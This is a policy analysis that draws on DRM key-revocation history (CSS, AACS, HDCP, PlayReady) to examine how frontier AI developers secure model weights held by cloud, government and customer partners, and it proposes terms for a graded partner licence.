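Keys shared by many copies of a program take longer to revoke. AACS LA must hold back the new block for 60 days, and the 30-day ban on sales starts only when it releases the block. The whole process takes about 135 days. During the last 90 days, the maker must make a good-faith effort to replace the key in a substantial majority of its products. AACS LA may allow up to 90 more days if the maker proposes a workable repair for products already in use.

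| Step | Key unique to one player | Key shared by many players |
|---|---|---|
| Maker replies to the notice | 15 days | 15 days |
| Arbitration | About 30 days | About 30 days |
| AACS LA holds back the new block | No fixed delay | 60 days, or up to 150 |
| Ban on selling products with the new block | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | About 75 days | About 135 days, or up to 225 |

A maker that ignores the first notice gets a second one and ten more days, but AACS LA may stop filling its orders for new keys in the meantime. A maker that ignores both notices loses the right to object. When AACS LA acts on a threatened leak, it must give an extra ten days' warning before the first notice.

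A maker that consents avoids arbitration and may keep its key longer. AACS LA may give it up to 90 days to repair its products, so a unique key could last 105 days with consent but only 75 after a quick arbitration. This gives makers a reason to cooperate but leaves new discs exposed for longer.

Shared keys also expire on a schedule, whether or not they have leaked. AACS LA revokes each one in the first regular block it issues at least 17 months after delivering the key. A shared key that leaks at 14 months old could expire on schedule before a disputed revocation ends.

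When a leak leads to a key's revocation, the maker must find out what went wrong. It must usually pay an approved expert to examine every design that used the key, and one of its officers must certify that the products comply or that the maker will repair them. Missing the deadline for the report and certification is a breach that the maker cannot cure. If the maker says the key didn't come from its products, AACS LA can send an outside auditor to check how the maker stores its secrets. AACS LA has no general right to conduct such audits.

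The maker must also give AACS LA a sample of any repaired product at least five days before selling it. AACS LA doesn't have to test the sample, and the maker doesn't have to wait for its comments. The check on the repair can therefore be much weaker than the investigation of the leak.

### The Xing DVD player, 1999

The best-known failure by a single licensee involved XingDVD, a Windows program for playing DVDs from Xing Technology, a RealNetworks subsidiary. According to the usual account, Xing failed to hide its player key properly. In October 1999, a small group of programmers released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs.

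CSS had a way to revoke a leaked player key. Each DVD stores about 400 encrypted copies of the disc's key, one for each player key, and the studios could have left the copy for Xing's key off new discs. That would have achieved little, because CSS used short keys and a weak cipher. People soon worked out many of the other player keys, and within weeks a published analysis explained how to unlock a disc without any player key.

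Xing's mistake exposed every DVD, including those not yet made, and no later change to CSS fixed this. DVD CCA and the studios sued to stop people from distributing DeCSS. A more careful licensee would probably have only delayed the break, since anyone who got one key from any of hundreds of licensed products could have begun the same work.

### AACS software players, 2007

AACS had much stronger encryption and a practical way to revoke keys, and attackers tested it within a year of the first players going on sale. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a post from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that programs for copying individual discs had appeared by the end of 2006. In late February 2007, a player key that could open every disc that worked with that player appeared online. The early leaks came from playback software for computers.

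The first discs to block the leaked keys were due to go on sale on 22 May, almost three months later. Much of the delay came from the licence, which then gave makers 90 days' notice so they could update their products. Customers who got the new discs early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked.

But on 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its program to copy the new discs. It had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked the others. AACS LA could find out which player the key came from by examining SlySoft's program, but it would then have to wait another 90 days. Princeton CITP pointed out that an attacker could collect several keys and release them one at a time. Even if the contract set a shorter wait, pressing and shipping new discs would take at least several weeks.

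Under the current contract, revoking a shared key takes about 105 days if the maker takes its full 15 days to consent, compared with the 90 days' notice in 2007. The scheduled expiry also limits the damage, because it ends the usefulness of a stolen key even if AACS LA never learns of the theft.

The licensor still considered the system a success. In a 2012 filing with the US Copyright Office, Turnbull said AACS resisted easy attacks partly because it could revoke compromised keys. The filing aimed to keep legal protection for AACS, so it presented the technology favourably. Revocation did force sellers of copying programs to keep finding new keys and updating their products. This made copying less convenient, but customers who bought the latest program could still copy new films.

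### The HDCP master key, 2010

The HDCP leak was worse because it exposed the secret the licensor used to generate every device's keys. On 14 September 2010, news sites reported that someone had posted this master key online, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel confirmed two days later that the key was genuine and said it was investigating how someone had obtained it.

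Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains why the leak defeated both purposes of HDCP. When a player and a screen connect, each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret. This works only because the licensor calculates all the private keys from one master key. With that key, an eavesdropper could calculate the two devices' private keys and decrypt the film, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make devices that licensed products would accept.

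Revocation could not solve this. If Digital Content Protection had put an unlicensed device's number on its revocation list, the manufacturer could have generated another number with valid keys. Revoking every existing device would have stopped millions of customers from watching films on equipment that worked as promised. The current HDCP licence also forbids the licensor from revoking products just because outsiders have broken HDCP in general.

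No licensee seems to have caused the master key leak. Researchers had warned in 2001 that someone could reconstruct the master key from the keys of a modest number of devices. Princeton CITP treated the leak as the outcome those researchers had predicted, though whoever posted the key could have obtained it another way. Even a perfect robustness clause would not have fixed the mathematical weakness in the licensor's own scheme.

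Intel told reporters that HDCP would remain effective. According to TechSpot, the company expected several hundred licensees to keep using the system and pointed to legal remedies against anyone who sold devices based on the leaked key. This view was realistic, since large manufacturers did not want to lose their licences. Princeton CITP reached a similar conclusion but was more critical, calling HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

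Later versions of HDCP use different cryptography and do not depend on the leaked key. The old version remained in use for compatibility, which made LegendSky's converters valuable.

### The Canal+ set-top box, 2022 to 2024

The licensor took about two years to revoke the certificate of a set-top box from Canal+, a pay-TV company that operates in France, Poland and other countries, even though it knew which product had leaked and agreed that the certificate was compromised. Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady security research* (2022) revealed that the box still had vulnerabilities known for three years. The lab used them to obtain the secret key behind the box's PlayReady certificate.

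With one stolen certificate, the lab could obtain keys for any of more than 18,000 Canal+ titles, including films on 48-hour rental, because the company's licence server failed to check whether a request came from a real subscriber or whether the subscriber had paid for the film. Canal+ also did not watermark its films to identify the account that received them, so it would have struggled to trace any leaked copies.

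Security Explorations sent the research to Microsoft's security response centre in July 2022. Microsoft closed the case the following month, saying that nobody had compromised a server. In October, the PlayReady team told the lab that each service was responsible for checking its own subscribers. If a service failed to do this, Microsoft wrote, "a client-side secret theft is game over." It added that it could not track how several hundred services handled these checks.

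Both the box's maker and Canal+ contributed to the damage. The unpatched box exposed the certificate, and Canal+'s server lacked the checks that would have kept that one certificate from opening everything. Canal+'s own security standard called for testing and certification under a scheme run by France's national cybersecurity agency. It is unclear whether this box was certified, but certification could not have protected it from known flaws its maker left unpatched.

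The PlayReady team agreed that the box appeared to break the compliance or robustness rules. It decided not to revoke the certificate immediately, but said it would probably do so once the manufacturer, Advanced Digital Broadcast, fixed the box. According to the lab, Microsoft saw no sign of large-scale piracy and was under no strong pressure from content owners. In December 2022, Microsoft expected the repair to be done by March 2023.

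In October 2023, news outlets reported that Canal+ had permanently closed its video-on-demand service on some older boxes and planned to do the same on others. In July 2024, the lab found that the library was still exposed. The revocation came on 12 August 2024, 22 months after the PlayReady team took up the case and just over two years after the first report.

Revoking the certificate made little difference. Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady WMRMECC256 Key / root key issue (attack #5)* (2024) reported that the lab got its software working again in less than an hour by using a different PlayReady identity. The server still did not check who was asking, so any valid identity would work.

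### PlayReady certificates on GitHub, 2025

The next leak came in the summer of 2025, when a GitHub account published PlayReady certificates for both SL2000 and SL3000 devices, according to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*. Microsoft had created the SL3000 level for 4K films, and someone with an SL3000 certificate and its secret keys could pose as a trusted television and request keys for the best version of a film. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported in August that the source of the leak was unknown. It is therefore impossible to say which licensee, if any, was at fault.

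Microsoft sent GitHub, which it owns, a takedown notice on 17 July, and GitHub removed the collection and two copies of it. Microsoft did not mention the SL2000 certificates in the notice, and they were still online when TorrentFreak reported the story at the end of the month. Amazon suspended the Prime Video accounts of some people who had used the leaked certificates, but anyone who had downloaded them before the takedown still had copies.

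Microsoft has since changed the server software twice. Axinom, a DRM service provider, says in its *PlayReady API* release notes that Microsoft released version 4.7 on 4 September 2025 and required partners to install it within six months. The update added support for certificates with a second signature, which might help servers reject stolen certificates. Neither company linked the update to the leak.

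Version 4.8 followed in 2026 with a new revocation list. Fora Soft (2026) interprets the release as Microsoft's response to the leak, which is plausible given the timing. Microsoft announced the version to partners on 11 June, almost 11 months after the takedown, though it may have revoked some of the leaked certificates earlier through the old list.

Only services that adopt the new list will block the devices that Microsoft revokes from now on. Microsoft no longer updates the old list, because some devices have too little memory in their trusted execution environments to hold a longer one. A service that stays on version 4.7 or earlier will keep issuing licences to newly revoked devices, and its server will not report an error. Services have to upgrade their own servers, because Samsung fixes each television model's PlayReady software at the factory. According to Fora Soft, even Samsung's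 2026 televisions use version 4.5.

### Reasons for holding back

The strongest reason not to revoke a certificate is that paying customers may be using it. A certificate can cover a whole model of set-top box or television, and revoking it can cut off every household that owns one. Services then lose those viewers, as they do when they refuse devices with weak security levels. A recent update to PlayReady 4.8 lets services treat devices as revoked if they lack a particular security fix. Fora Soft advises services to test first how many older televisions would stop playing films.

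Licensors also have a reason to wait until the maker has repaired the product. If a licensor revokes the key while the product is still vulnerable, customers need a new key, and an attacker may be able to take that one too. AACS LA's extra 90 days for a workable repair reflects the same reasoning. The argument weakens as the delay grows, and it does not justify Microsoft's wait of well over a year after the expected repair date.

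Microsoft's argument about low piracy was less convincing. Security Explorations objected that the vulnerability had been available for more than four years, and that without watermarks nobody could know how many films people had copied. The lab's account is the only public record of Microsoft's reasons, and the lab had an interest in showing that its findings were serious. Its objection still holds, because a lack of reported piracy is weak evidence of low piracy when the service can't trace copies.

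Security Explorations' later paper, *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025), reported that Microsoft's activation service for Windows computers did not fully check the machines requesting identities and seemed to set no limit on how many identities one machine could obtain. If so, an attacker could replace a revoked identity faster than Microsoft could find and revoke the next one, which would make revocation almost pointless. Revocation works best when valid keys are hard to get, as they are in a well-protected Blu-ray player.

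The table sorts the five leaks by their main cause. The 2007 leak's classification is arguable, because even a careful maker would have struggled to hide a key in ordinary computer software.

| Main cause | Case | What was exposed | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless licensee | Xing DVD player, 1999 | A player key, and soon every DVD | Lawsuits | CSS never recovered |
| Careless licensee, arguably | AACS software players, 2007 | All discs already released | New discs that shut out the leaked keys | About three months, with another key in use before the discs went on sale |
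| Flaw in the licensor's own system | HDCP master key, 2010 | The means to generate keys for any device | Confirmation by Intel and reliance on the law | Two days to confirm; no repair for the old version |
| Unpatched product | Canal+ set-top box, 2022 | More than 18,000 titles | Certificate revoked | About two years, then less than an hour to get around it |
| Unknown leaker | PlayReady SL3000 certificates, 2025 | Credentials for the best versions of films | Takedown, account suspensions and later a new revocation list | Almost 11 months from takedown to new list |

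## Who outside the developer holds frontier model weights today, and on what terms?

No leading AI developer appears to have published the contract under which a partner holds its model's weights, whereas AACS LA publishes the contract that every maker of Blu-ray players signs. Product documentation, announcements and safety policies show where many copies of the weights are, but much less about who can read them.

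### Cloud companies and investors

Amazon's customers can use Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, a service that rents out access to models from several developers. According to Amazon's documentation, the developer delivers a model and Amazon copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs. The developer has no access to those accounts. Amazon presents this as a privacy protection, since Anthropic cannot see what Amazon's customers type. Anthropic also cannot check for itself who has opened or copied the weights. Amazon does not say who controls the encryption keys for the stored weights, or how many of its engineers could obtain a readable copy.

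A cloud company can also sell access to a model without holding its weights. When Microsoft added Claude to its Foundry service in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft handled access and billing. A customer would notice little difference between this arrangement and one in which the cloud company holds the weights.

Anthropic rents much of its infrastructure from other companies. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment firm's account of Anthropic's finances, lists up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips starting in 2027, and a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX's Colossus clusters. All three companies develop models that compete with Claude, and Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's strategic business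 partners mainly hold non-voting shares. This limits their influence over Anthropic but doesn't affect who has physical access to the machines.

Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. According to the announcement, these rights cover model weights. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods are separate and may end sooner. The terms also include something close to a compliance rule. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build artificial general intelligence before an expert panel had confirmed that anyone had reached it, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies published no equivalent of a robustness rule, so outsiders don't know how well Microsoft must protect the weights or what it would owe if it lost them.

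### Devices, classified networks and customers' buildings

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests too demanding for the device. If the Gemini-based models run there, Apple holds weights derived from a competitor's model. The companies did not disclose whether Apple received Gemini's original weights or only a version made for it, and any security terms are not public.

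Before sending a request, an Apple device checks that the server is running software Apple has published for inspection. This check protects the user's data from Apple but does little to protect Google, because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and decides which versions to approve.

Governments hold copies of model weights on networks cut off from the internet. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Anthropic announced versions of Claude for classified work in June 2025. The public knows almost nothing about who holds the keys in these installations, and some secrecy is reasonable, since describing the defences would help spies. OpenAI disclosed slightly more about its agreement with the US defence department in February 2026. It said that the models would run only in the cloud, not on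 equipment in the field, and that OpenAI would operate the safety systems around them, but these terms cover use and don't settle who could copy the weights.

Developers have the least control when a model is installed on a customer's premises. Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, machines that a customer can keep in its own building and disconnect from the internet. Google and the chip maker Nvidia have said the system uses encrypted processing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which could keep the weights hidden from the customer. The full terms are also private.

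At least one customer has leaked a model's weights. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on a public website. Mistral's chief executive said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy. The model was old, so the damage was small. The customer had received the weights legitimately, so strictly nobody had stolen them.

| Example | Where the weights are | Who could read a plain copy | What is public |
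|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Accounts run by Amazon | Possibly some Amazon staff; key control undisclosed | Anthropic has no access to the accounts |
| OpenAI's models at Microsoft | Microsoft's data centres | Probably Microsoft, which has rights to the weights | Length of the rights and some limits on use |
| Apple's models based on Gemini | Apple's devices and servers | Probably Apple | Where the models run |
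| OpenAI's model on Venado | A US government laboratory | Undisclosed | That the agreement exists |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | The customer's building | Nobody at the customer, if the encryption works | The general design |

### Whose staff count as insiders?

Developers' safety frameworks, which state what protection a model needs once it reaches a given level of capability, are the closest public equivalent to robustness rules for weights. Anthropic first applied its third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It promised that the ASL-3 security standard would give strong protection against most attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of these attackers, which includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and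 employees. It also criticises Anthropic for being vague about the resources it would devote to containment.

The standard also briefly covered partners, requiring Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company could not be keeping this commitment, because a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but he reasoned that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines that run Claude.

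Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections covered every cloud deployment, but that he could not comment on specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover theft by a partner's executives. An amendment had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. He read "insiders" to include people at partner companies.

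Habryka objected that everyone he had asked thought an insider meant someone who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that so many people at partners had authorised access to the weights. He then conceded that the policy referred to access to the systems, which is broader, and that he had been unable to find out why it was worded that way.

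Habryka reads the text more accurately, since the list of attackers refers to "internal employees" and the policy deals with partners' environments separately. Karnofsky's view of the danger is still reasonable, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face prosecution and lose many other customers. Habryka himself put the chance at about 6% that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. But a cloud provider in a DRM-style licence would need to know whether it was responsible for stopping theft by its own engineers, and even Anthropic's staff had trouble saying whether the standard covered those engineers.

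Anthropic could also change the standard on its own. It made the amendment in a footnote on 14 May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy around published safety plans and risk reports. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the older policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. A studio that relied on AACS could see the maker's obligations in a contract and sue over some of them, but nobody outside Anthropic had such a right under its policy.

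The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about weights. Developers that sign it must decide which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, decrypt them only for legitimate use, and adopt encrypted processing as soon as it is feasible. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. Read literally, the register must include a partner's machines, but the code does not bind the partner unless it has also signed as a developer. The developer supplying the weights must still obtain these protections from the partner by contract.

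### RAND's five levels

DRM licences grade a device mainly by whether it decrypts films in protected hardware. In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND instead assigned security levels to a whole system according to the attackers it could probably stop. RAND based the measures for each level on consultation with security experts, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Examples of added protection |
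|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls and a cloud provider's ordinary physical security |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Encryption keys in a management system; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Encrypted processing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
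| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because weights are large. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware lets one megabyte a second leave the building. A thief who took over the whole connection would need more than 11 days to send out a copy, and defenders might notice that customers were getting no answers. The limit would hardly slow a service that sends its customers text.

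RAND said the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It did not appoint test bodies, and a data centre cannot get an SL3 certificate from it. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A licensor would therefore struggle to defend an SL4 finding in arbitration, whereas AACS LA could point to a failed test.

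A model's security level also depends on every copy of its weights. RAND warned that thieves could still steal an otherwise secure developer's weights if a less secure copy existed elsewhere. If an SL4 developer places its model with an SL2 partner, the weights are protected only to SL2.

Developers have used the scale despite these problems. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends RAND levels for its capability thresholds, up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND has also published a similar five-level scale for developers' research secrets and counted 44 ways to attack them.

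The most detailed extension so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written with input from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. It covers SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024, and assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It aims to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

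The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only signed and tested code could run there. Each enclave would have to fit inside one building, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks. Nobody could enter the protected areas alone, even with the highest clearance.

This design covers training and use inside the developer. It would rule out most of the partnerships described above, because a cloud company cannot sell a model to the public from a network with no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a model able to automate AI research might be worth more used inside the developer than sold to customers, which would make the restriction easier to accept. They also concede that private vetting of staff may be inadequate without government help, and a partner would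 have the same problem with its own staff.

### Proving what a processor is running

A streaming server checks a device's certificate to determine whether to send it the key that decrypts a film. A developer could run a similar check on a partner's machine using remote attestation, in which the machine's hardware signs a report that shows a distant party what software the machine is running. Remote attestation works together with confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area.

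Suppose a developer delivers encrypted weights to a cloud company but keeps the key on its own server. The exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The cloud machine starts up, and its processor records a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
2. The developer's server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the number, the fingerprints and a fresh public key. It signs with a secret built into the chip, which the chip maker has certified.
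4. The developer checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with its approved list, and confirms that the chip maker has not revoked the certificate.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights key so that only that protected area can open it.

The cloud company would then run the model, but its administrators could not read the weights. The developer could refuse a key to a machine with outdated software, much as PlayReady servers refuse revoked devices. It could also require machines to request the key again every day, so that it could stop a partner from using the model by refusing. This would fail if the partner had already extracted the weights, because it would no longer need the key.

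Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential computing in June 2025. RAND's experts had overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. There is little public evidence of how widely cloud companies now use it for frontier weights. Clinton refused to discuss partnerships, so Anthropic's protections may be stronger or weaker than outsiders think.

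Available chips still have security gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who defeats that processor may reach the weights. An attacker might also extract data by chaining together operations from approved programs that are harmless individually. Research on Ascend-CC suggests removing the main processor from the parts of the system that must be trusted. Another option is to permit only a small set of operations that have been checked both individually and in combination.

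Physical attacks are a greater problem for licensing because the partner owns the building. Chip makers generally exclude these attacks from their security guarantees. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestation reports on Intel systems and, on an AMD system, private keys from software running inside the protected area. A dishonest partner with a stolen attestation key could send the developer a valid report from an unprotected machine. The leaked PlayReady certificates posed the same problem, but they could be used to obtain only films.

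Attestation could stop a curious administrator or a hacker who broke into the partner's network. But the partner company itself, with its own laboratory and unsupervised access to the machines, could probably defeat it. The developer would still need inspectors, locked racks or some other reason to trust the partner.

### DRM products for models

Irdeto, the DRM company that also tests Widevine devices, now sells a version of its technology for AI. Its *AI model protection to enable digital rights management* describes tying a model to particular processors and software versions, limiting how long or how much it is used, and preventing copies from running elsewhere. These are the vendor's own claims. The paper's examples are mostly specialised models in cars, medical devices and video games, where a manufacturer sells thousands of units and cannot guard each one.

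A European research project called AIDRM is working on similar protection and plans to combine trusted execution environments, attestation and licences tied cryptographically to a model. ITEA's *AIDRM* lists Irdeto, the chip maker NXP, Nokia's Belgian company and several universities among the participants, but none of the leading developers of frontier models. The project's organisers say there is no established equivalent of DRM for AI, which is fair even though Irdeto already has a product.

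A licence check added to an ordinary copy of a model would be easy to remove. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that runs the model only if the user presents a valid signature from the model's owner. Anyone who can see the whole program can delete the check and keep the model. The paper proposes building the check into the model's calculations so that removing it would cost about as much as training the model again.

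Cheng and colleagues also prove that, under any such scheme, an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can reconstruct the model from those answers. With ordinary resources this may be impractical, but their strongest construction needs a form of program-scrambling that nobody can yet run efficiently on a large neural network. The version they built provides what they call "next-day security", using hidden fingerprints to detect unauthorised use afterwards and financial penalties to punish it. This might deter a company that has posted a deposit, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

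### Access without a copy

A developer can give trusted customers more access to a model without giving them the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a tiered system in which it would vet a partner's trustworthiness and intended use before relaxing the normal safeguards. It released Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June 2026. Those partners could send requests to the model, which is a serious privilege if the model is good at finding software flaws, but they did not receive a copy of the weights.

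A developer can also withdraw hosted access in minutes. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the US government's power to shut the company down as a new risk for its planned IPO. A government that wanted to stop a hosted model could order the developer and its cloud providers to shut it down. If dozens of customers held readable weights, the government would have to find every copy.

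Trusted access therefore resembles a streaming subscription more than a manufacturer's DRM licence. Developers learn from the vetting how to investigate a partner and cut it off, but not whether that partner could keep weights secure. An excellent hospital or software company might use a model responsibly and still have only SL2 security.

### Export rules and private law

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that lasted only a few months. It controlled exports of the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for most destinations, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 close allies that met the government's security conditions.

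This was close to a graded licence, because trusted holders could receive weights on easier terms if they protected them. But the grade depended heavily on nationality, and a data centre in an allied country can still be badly run. The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of it, so nobody learned whether the security conditions worked. General export law still restricts dealings with sanctioned parties and some military uses, but it does not set a standard for a partner's data centre.

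Private law's protection of weights is uncertain too. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not cover model weights because they are arguably functional, like a procedure, rather than creative expression. Without copyright, contract claims are weaker, since US federal copyright law can override a state-law claim that merely recreates protection Congress has not granted. The DMCA, which helped the studios stop RealDVD within days, may also offer little help because it protects access to copyrighted works.

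Henderson and Lemley add that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They think many of the restrictions should not be enforceable, especially those that prevent competition or discourage honest research, and would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to ban.

The case against enforceability is strongest for standard terms that millions of users accept with a click. Lawyers on both sides negotiate a contract with Amazon or a defence ministry, however, and the partner makes specific promises, such as to guard a room or report an intrusion. A court could enforce those promises whether or not copyright protects the weights. The developer can also threaten to withhold its next model, although that threat is weaker against a cloud company it depends on.

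Trade secret law gives a developer better protection than copyright. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of valuable secret information seek damages and court orders against someone who takes or discloses it improperly, and stealing it can also be a crime. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. That case did not involve weights, but a developer could similarly argue that its weights are trade secrets.

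Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that gave partners its weights without security terms might lose both the weights and its trade secret claim. Strict terms in a partner's contract make theft harder and help show a court that the developer treated the weights as secret.

Legal protection for secret weights weakens once they become public. After Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies had already spread. A developer might still sue the partner that leaked its weights, but it would have a much weaker claim against a stranger who downloaded them later and had never signed an agreement.

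## What would a graded licence for weight-holding partners need, and would it work?

The Mistral leak began with a customer that had received the weights legitimately, and a licence for weight-holding partners would have to govern such customers. Nobody appears to have published such a licence. The closest proposal is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which considers how the United States and its allies could share a frontier model they had trained together. Users in every country could send requests to one central service, or the allies could transfer the model to a "licensed entity" in a participating state, and that entity would offer access to users there. According to the paper, some states and companies would probably want the weights themselves, partly because running the model in several places could reduce delays.

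*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a related approach for science. If a model is too dangerous to publish but useful for research, its developer could let only credentialed researchers download it. However, the paper argues against relying on licence terms alone. It cites reports that people used Meta's published models for military purposes although the licence forbade this, and concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public. A licence for partners would therefore have to work mainly by preventing leaks.

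The clauses and tiers below are illustrative. They combine terms from DRM contracts with security measures that RAND and others recommend, and no source proposes the whole scheme.

### Everywhere the weights can be read

A cloud company rarely runs exactly the file it received. Its engineers may compress the model, convert it for a particular chip or train it further for a customer, and each result can be nearly as valuable as the original. The opening clause should therefore cover the original file and any copy, part or altered version from which someone could recover most of the model's abilities. AACS LA similarly protected the intermediate values in a player as well as the keys.

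The clause also has to cover the places where an encrypted file becomes readable. In a Blu-ray player these are a few chips on one board, but a large model runs on many processors, all of which people maintain, repair and eventually throw away.

| Where a readable copy can appear | What the licence could require |
|---|---|
| Delivery, when a machine first decrypts the file | Decryption only inside protected hardware |
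| Processor memory, while the model answers requests | Encrypted memory |
| Cables between processors that share one model | Encrypted connections |
| Crash reports and backups, which can copy memory to disk | A ban on both for machines that run the model |
| Engineering work to make the model faster | Random numbers in place of the real weights |
| Discarded disks | Destruction on site in front of a witness |

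Random numbers can stand in for the real weights because a model's speed depends mostly on its size and structure. Engineers can do much of their tuning on a dummy model that has the same structure but is worthless to a thief. They need the real weights to check whether a compressed version still gives good answers, but the developer can run that check on its own machines.

This list will be incomplete. RAND identified about 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and warned that a weakness to just one is usually enough to compromise an organisation's security. A partner could also do something the drafters never considered, as Kaleidescape did with the DVD licence. The licence should therefore forbid any handling of the weights that it does not list, unless the developer approves it in writing. The developer would have to answer within a fixed time, say ten working days, or engineers under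 pressure to fix a fault would stop asking.

The partner would also keep a register of every copy. Following RAND's advice to centralise copies on a few monitored systems would make the register much easier to check. But a register lists only the copies that somebody chose to enter, so it is mainly useful for catching carelessness.

### Attackers instead of tools

AACS LA sets its robustness standard by the tools an attacker uses, which suits a disc player that a hobbyist might take apart. Someone stealing weights from a data centre may not need tools. An administrator might already have permission to copy the file, or a criminal group might bribe a guard. AACS LA also excludes confidential professional tools from its standard, and the same exclusion in a licence for weight-holding partners could leave out attacks by a cloud company's own engineers.

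A licence for weights could instead list the attackers the partner must stop: criminal groups, insiders and states. It should define an insider as anyone who works for the partner or its contractors, including executives, because Anthropic's staff and critics disagreed about whether Anthropic's own standard covered such people.

| Event | Rule based on tools | Rule based on attackers |
|---|---|---|
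| A hacker uses free software to enter an unpatched server | Breach | Breach |
| An administrator copies the weights with confidential in-house tools | Possibly excused | Breach |
| A criminal group bribes a guard to let it in | Not clearly covered | Breach |
| A foreign intelligence service takes a processor apart in a laboratory | Allowed, if the attack was difficult | Breach only if the partner left out an agreed protection |

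The last row is more lenient because no partner could truthfully promise to stop every state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. A cloud company that signed such a promise would risk breaking it, and one that refused might be the more honest partner. Against states, the licence should require specific protections and prompt reporting. Against criminals and insiders, it could make the partner responsible for any theft of the weights, since the partner hires the staff and controls physical access.

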